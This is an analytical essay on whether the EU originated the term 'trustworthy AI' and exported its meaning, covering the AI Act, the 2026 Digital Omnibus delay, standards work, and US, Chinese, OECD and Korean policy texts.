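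In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that EU legislators changed the meaning of "trustworthy" by conflating the trustworthiness of AI with the acceptability of its risks. They review research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and oversells what its regulation can achieve. People may not trust a system that passes the legal test, or they may trust a system more than it deserves.

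Article 9 largely supports their argument. It requires providers to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", without specifying how much risk that is, and the provider makes the initial judgment. But no AI system is free of risk, so any law that allows AI on the market has to tolerate some. High-risk systems must also keep logs and allow human oversight, however small their remaining risk, so acceptable risk is not the only requirement.

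For Stix's claim, this means the match in the table is mostly one of topics. The experts asked whether a system was lawful, ethical and robust, while a provider under the Act has to ask whether it has followed the required procedures and whether the remaining risk is tolerable. If Laux and his co-authors are right, the Act added a sixth meaning, "acceptably risky", to the five that Stix found in "trustworthy AI".

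Ferrario, a philosopher of technology, is closer to Stix. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), Ferrario considers the Guidelines the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness and holds that Articles 8 to 15 implement the seven requirements. The gaps in the table count against this view as much as against Stix's footnote.

Ferrario also finds that the Act inherits from the Guidelines the assumption that people can trust an AI system itself, not only its makers. Ferrario accepts this assumption, using the philosopher Katherine Hawley's idea that to trust people is to believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it. For an AI system, the commitments are documented requirements such as accuracy and fairness. If the Act rests on this assumption, Stix's complaint about treating technology as a person also applies to the law. But the commitments in a technical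 document are the provider's, and the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers and would work just as well if nobody trusted an AI system.

Ferrario mainly asks when an updated system still counts as the same one. Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which emergency patients to treat first. During an outbreak that mostly affects older people, the provider retrains it every night for a month and adds constraints to make it fairer to them. Its accuracy holds steady and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. Under the Act, the clinicians are right if the provider did not plan the changes in the original assessment and they affect the system's compliance or intended purpose.

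To settle such disputes, someone has to measure how trustworthy the system was before and after. The Act's recitals refer to "high levels of trustworthiness", but Ferrario points out that the law has no method for calculating them. Ferrario proposes a combined score for qualities such as accuracy, safety and fairness, with a new assessment when the score drops into a lower band. A temporary decline in one quality could be tolerable if the others stayed high. That fits badly with the Guidelines, because a hospital could make up for unfairness to older patients with better accuracy. Ferrario does identify a real gap, since the definition had no thresholds in 2019 and the Act mostly leaves providers to choose their own.

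### Standards and the delay

Technical standards are supposed to fill much of this gap. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the obligations it covers. Providers may comply in another way, but they must show how. In practice, standards committees will decide much of what the Act's requirements mean.

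Stix saw an early sign of the EU's influence in ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020, an overview of trustworthiness in AI by two international standards organisations. She noted that the group behind it worked on topics the proposed Act also covered, such as documentation, accuracy and robustness. She inferred that standards committees had adopted some of the EU's terms and thinking, at the very least to preempt the coming regulation.

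The dates make this doubtful. The overview appeared in 2020 and the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, so the overview might have been written with a law in mind but could not have drawn on the Act's articles. It could have borrowed from the Guidelines, but the committee responsible for it had set up a study group on trustworthiness in April 2018, two months before the Commission set up the expert group. A shared interest in reliable and secure software explains the overlap at least as well. The overview is also a technical report, which describes a subject without setting requirements, so following it would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

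A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, is writing the European standards. One of its projects is titled "AI trustworthiness framework" and covers logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Separate projects cover bias and data quality, so "trustworthiness" has a narrower meaning here than in the Guidelines. Ferrario's 2026 paper describes the standards as still in development, and in July of that year the EU's legislators gave their delay as a reason for amending the Act.

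Under the original timetable, most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union amended the Act with the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Negotiators agreed on it in May 2026, Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and both signed it on 8 July. They explained that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

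The Omnibus postpones the obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also goes further than the original Act by banning systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent and by letting more organisations use sensitive data to correct bias. The article on bias data is numbered 4a, as Parliament's article of principles would have been.

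In late 2026, the obligations that Stix matched to the seven requirements are law but do not yet apply. A company that sells the interview software in Europe must obey discrimination and data protection law, but Article 10 does not yet require it to check its training data for bias against accents.

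## Did other governments take the term from the EU, and its meaning with it?

Stix claims that others took the term from the EU, mostly without its definition. She bases this on a review of policy documents, checking whether each one uses the phrase, explains it and refers to the Guidelines.

EU member states preserved the definition best. Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands adopted the concept in their national strategies or policy papers. Stix finds this unsurprising, because many countries had no full AI strategy yet and the EU wanted its members to coordinate. *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future* (Stix, 2022), a companion chapter on the EU's own policies, treats trustworthy AI as the guiding principle of a long series of measures, from the European Parliament's rules on robotics to the proposed AI Act.

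Her evidence from outside the EU is more mixed. These are the main texts:

| Text | Wording | Does it define the term? | Does it cite the Guidelines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation on AI, May 2019 | "Trustworthy AI" | Partly, through five principles | No |
| G20 AI Principles, June 2019 | "Trustworthy AI" | Not according to Stix | No, the G20 used the OECD text |
| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | "Trustworthiness" of the AI life cycle | Only through its own principles | No |
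| EU-US Pittsburgh statement, September 2021 | "Trustworthy AI" | No | No, it cites the OECD |
| US Executive Order 13859, February 2019 | "Trustworthy systems that use AI technologies" | No | No |
| NIST standards plan, August 2019 | "Trustworthy AI technology" | Not according to Stix | No |
| US Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | "Trustworthy AI", in the title | Not according to Stix | No |
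| China's Ethical Norms, September 2021 | "Trustworthiness", next to "controllability" | No | No |

The Pittsburgh statement is her strongest example. The EU was one of its two authors, yet its text on trustworthy AI refers to the OECD and not to the EU's own Guidelines.

Stix concludes that the EU has exercised some soft power, meaning influence through attraction, but "only in description and not in content". She says the term spread because it was catchy and because governments had to produce AI policies quickly, with little to go on, and found it easier to align with others who had already started.

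She underrates the content of some of these texts. Executive Order 13960, which she says lacks any concrete idea of trustworthy AI, sets out nine principles requiring federal agencies' use of AI to be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable, traceable and monitored, among other things. The order never states that these principles define "trustworthy AI", but given the order's title, they can hardly describe anything else. UNESCO's text describes trustworthiness as the result of putting its principles into practice, which is a loose definition.

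Stix is also inconsistent about the G20. She writes that its principles have "completely detached themselves" from the original meaning, because they refer back to the OECD and don't define the term. But the G20 ministers drew the principles in their annex from the OECD Recommendation, so the two texts have much the same content. Stix accepts that the OECD text matches many of the EU's requirements. The G20 did weaken the text in another way, since the G20 (2019) "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the OECD's recommendations to governments.

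### The American comparison

Stix argues that the phrase came from the EU mainly by comparing US documents from before and after the expert group's draft of December 2018. She lists about a dozen earlier documents in which she found no variation of "trustworthy AI", including White House reports from 2016, a 2017 bill and the National Security Strategy. She names four later documents that use the phrase: the interim report of a national security commission, the 2019 update of the government's AI research plan, NIST's standards plan and Executive Order 13960. Stix says Executive Order 13859 "comes close" to using the phrase. President Trump signed that order on 11 February 2019, eight weeks after the draft.

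One of her early documents, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), contradicts her. Its executive summary calls for AI systems that are "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". A passage on building trust says that the complex systems people trust tend to be transparent, credible, auditable, reliable and recoverable (a user can take back control). Transparency, auditability, reliability and human control also appear in the Guidelines, but the US government published its list more than two years before the expert group's draft.

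The 2016 plan also undermines one of Stix's later examples. She counts the 2019 update as a sign of the EU's influence, but its wording could have come from the 2016 plan. According to Miliard's *Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity*, the update calls for technologies that are "reliable, dependable, safe, and trustworthy", which is the 2016 phrase with one word added.

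NIST's plan also has an American source. Executive Order 13859 instructed NIST to write the plan and asked for standards that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" systems, and NIST repeated those three adjectives. Stix notes that "reliability" and "robustness" match part of the EU's definition, but the match is weak evidence that the EU influenced NIST, because NIST was using the order's words. If the EU influenced the wording, it did so through the people who drafted the order, and they had little time to absorb a European consultation draft.

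The comparison has other weaknesses. Stix calls it preliminary and doesn't explain how she chose the documents. At least four of the documents she lists as lacking the phrase date from 2019, so American officials and legislators kept writing about AI without it after the draft came out. Even if no document before December 2018 had used the phrase and every later one had, that would show only that the phrase became popular around then, when many governments and companies were writing AI principles.

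Stix admits much of this in a footnote, where she says it is difficult to know whether the EU shaped American usage or the US chose the term independently. This matters because her complaint that the term lost its meaning abroad assumes that other governments borrowed it from the EU. If American officials took "trustworthy" from their own research plan, they did not start with the EU's definition.

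### Earlier uses

People in computing used the word "trustworthy" before the EU applied it to AI. Bill Gates made "trustworthy computing" a company-wide programme at Microsoft in 2002, and used the term to mean software that is secure, private and reliable. Engineers who later applied the word to AI could therefore have taken it from computing rather than from ethics guidelines.

In China, the computer scientist He Jifeng proposed the concept of trustworthy AI at a Xiangshan Science Conference in November 2017, seven months before the EU's expert group existed and 13 months before its draft. The Chinese word, *kexin*, can also mean "trusted" or "credible", so the match with the English phrase isn't exact. Still, Stix's description of the EU's concept as novel can apply only to its definition.

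For China, Stix discusses only the Ethical Norms, which do not contain the phrase. She misses the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which came out two months earlier and has the phrase in its title. CAICT, a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, wrote it with a research lab of the online retailer JD. Its preface traces the global consensus on trustworthy AI to the G20 principles of 2019 and mentions the EU afterwards, together with the United States.

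The white paper also has a definition. It lists five characteristics, as Matt Sheehan sets out in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021):

- reliable and controllable
- transparent and explainable
- protective of data
- clear about who is responsible
- diverse and inclusive

Sheehan finds that these align closely with the OECD's principles and almost exactly with a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte. The white paper also reviews foreign initiatives, including White House orders, European rules and projects at IBM. Because so many models were available, the list alone doesn't show which one it was based on.

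China went further than the EU by offering outside testing of companies' AI products, whereas the EU's expert group had left companies to assess themselves. In April 2021 CAICT launched an evaluation programme for trustworthy AI and invited Chinese companies to submit their products. Sheehan expected the tests to be crude at first because the concepts are so hard to define.

### Did the OECD borrow from the EU?

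The case for European influence is stronger at the OECD, whose text both the G20 and the Pittsburgh statement used. The OECD adopted it on 22 May 2019, according to its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), six weeks after the EU published the final Guidelines. An announcement reposted in CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* mentions the European Commission's backing for the OECD's principles and the expert group's Guidelines in the same sentence.

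But the OECD had its own group of experts, which met from September 2018 to February 2019, while the EU's group was also drafting. The OECD's experts held their last meetings after the EU's draft was public. The two groups probably shared at least one member, the French computer scientist Nozha Boujemaa, a vice-chair of the EU's group. Ideas could easily have passed in either direction.

Stix notes that almost all AI ethics guidelines of the period covered similar areas, because their authors had read similar texts and reached similar conclusions. If so, the OECD's principles and the EU's requirements would likely resemble each other even if neither group had copied the other, which weakens her own inference.

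The resemblance is considerable, and it extends to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The agency published the framework in January 2023, about a month after Stix's article appeared, and it lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The table matches both lists to the EU's seven requirements.

| EU requirement (2019) | OECD principle (2019) | NIST characteristic (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Within "human-centred values and fairness" | None of its own |
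| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy falls within "human-centred values and fairness" | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
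| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None of its own |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

The OECD covers nearly everything on the EU's list, though in less detail and without an assessment list for developers. It has no separate "lawful" component, but it asks those who build and use AI to respect the rule of law. So Stix's conclusion that the EU influenced only how others describe AI doesn't fit the OECD. Either the OECD took some of the content along with the phrase, or it arrived at both without the EU's help.

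NIST's list is the more technical of the two. It divides robustness into three parts and leaves out effects on society, although the framework discusses these elsewhere. NIST also published a chart relating its characteristics to the OECD's principles, the proposed AI Act, Executive Order 13960 and a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", but not to the Guidelines.

Stix claims that the EU was the "first (and so far, only)" government to define its preferred term by clear requirements. It was probably the first. The US research plan of 2016 described what makes systems trusted, but in a single sentence, and He Jifeng was not speaking for a government.

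Stix's "only" was doubtful when she wrote it. Executive Order 13960 had set out its nine principles in 2020. A US law that took effect in January 2021 required NIST to develop common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, and NIST published a draft with all seven characteristics in August 2022, four months before her article. NIST's framework and the Guidelines are both voluntary and set no thresholds, so those features don't distinguish them.

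### Stix's forecast

Stix ends by asking whether the AI Act will spread as the phrase did. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to get others to adopt its rules. A company that wants to sell in the EU has to follow EU law, and if making separate versions of a product is expensive, it complies everywhere. Having paid to comply, it then has a reason to want the same rules at home, so that its local competitors have to pay too. Other governments may also copy a European law simply because it exists. Stix's example is California's privacy law, which followed the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR.

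There was political ambition behind the idea. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel both called for a GDPR for AI, as Siegmann and Anderljung recall in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Stix cites. They point out that if the EU's rules spread widely, the design of those rules matters to the whole world.

Stix thinks the AI Act will probably repeat the success of "trustworthy AI", though it is too early to be sure. This inference is weak because, by her own account, what spread was mostly the phrase. A government can put an attractive phrase in a strategy without spending money or making companies change their products. The Brussels effect depends on costs and market access, so the spread of a phrase is poor evidence for it.

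Her concrete evidence was Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022. Like the AI Act, it took a risk-based approach and placed duties only on certain systems, which it called "high-impact". The bill never became law because it was still in committee when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, which ended all pending bills.

South Korea is a better example. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, and the law's full title mentions creating a foundation for trust. It requires risk management, explanations and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, much as the EU does for high-risk systems. It took effect on 22 January 2026, so Korean companies came under such duties before European ones, whose duties the EU has postponed. But the Korean law is much milder. It bans no uses of AI, and its maximum fine is 30 million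 won, roughly $20,000. Japan's AI law of May 2025 contains no fines.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the AI Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. Under experimentalist governance, authorities with similar aims try different rules and learn from each other's results. Korea fits this model fairly well because it adopted the general structure of the EU's law but chose its own level of strictness.

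The EU has also become less eager to export its rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a turn from regulation towards innovation, and the European Liberal Forum's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* argues that Europe should move beyond exporting regulation while the United States and China pursue their own approaches. Governments considering a copy of the AI Act can now see that the EU has delayed the central part of it.

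The term has spread further among other governments than the EU's law has. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The resolution explains the phrase with a list of qualities, including human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and privacy-preserving. By then, the United States was the term's most prominent sponsor.

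President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He kept Executive Order 13960, which he had signed in his first term, and built on it in July 2025 with an order against "woke AI". The new order requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, whereas the Guidelines list diversity among the requirements for trustworthy AI. This is a sharper change of meaning than any in Stix's review, although Executive Order 13960 was never presented as following the EU's definition.

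International summits still use the word "trustworthy". The declaration from Paris in February 2025 calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other qualities, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it. A year later, India made "Safe and Trusted AI" a theme of its own summit, replacing "trustworthy" with "trusted", though Stix had warned people not to confuse the two words.
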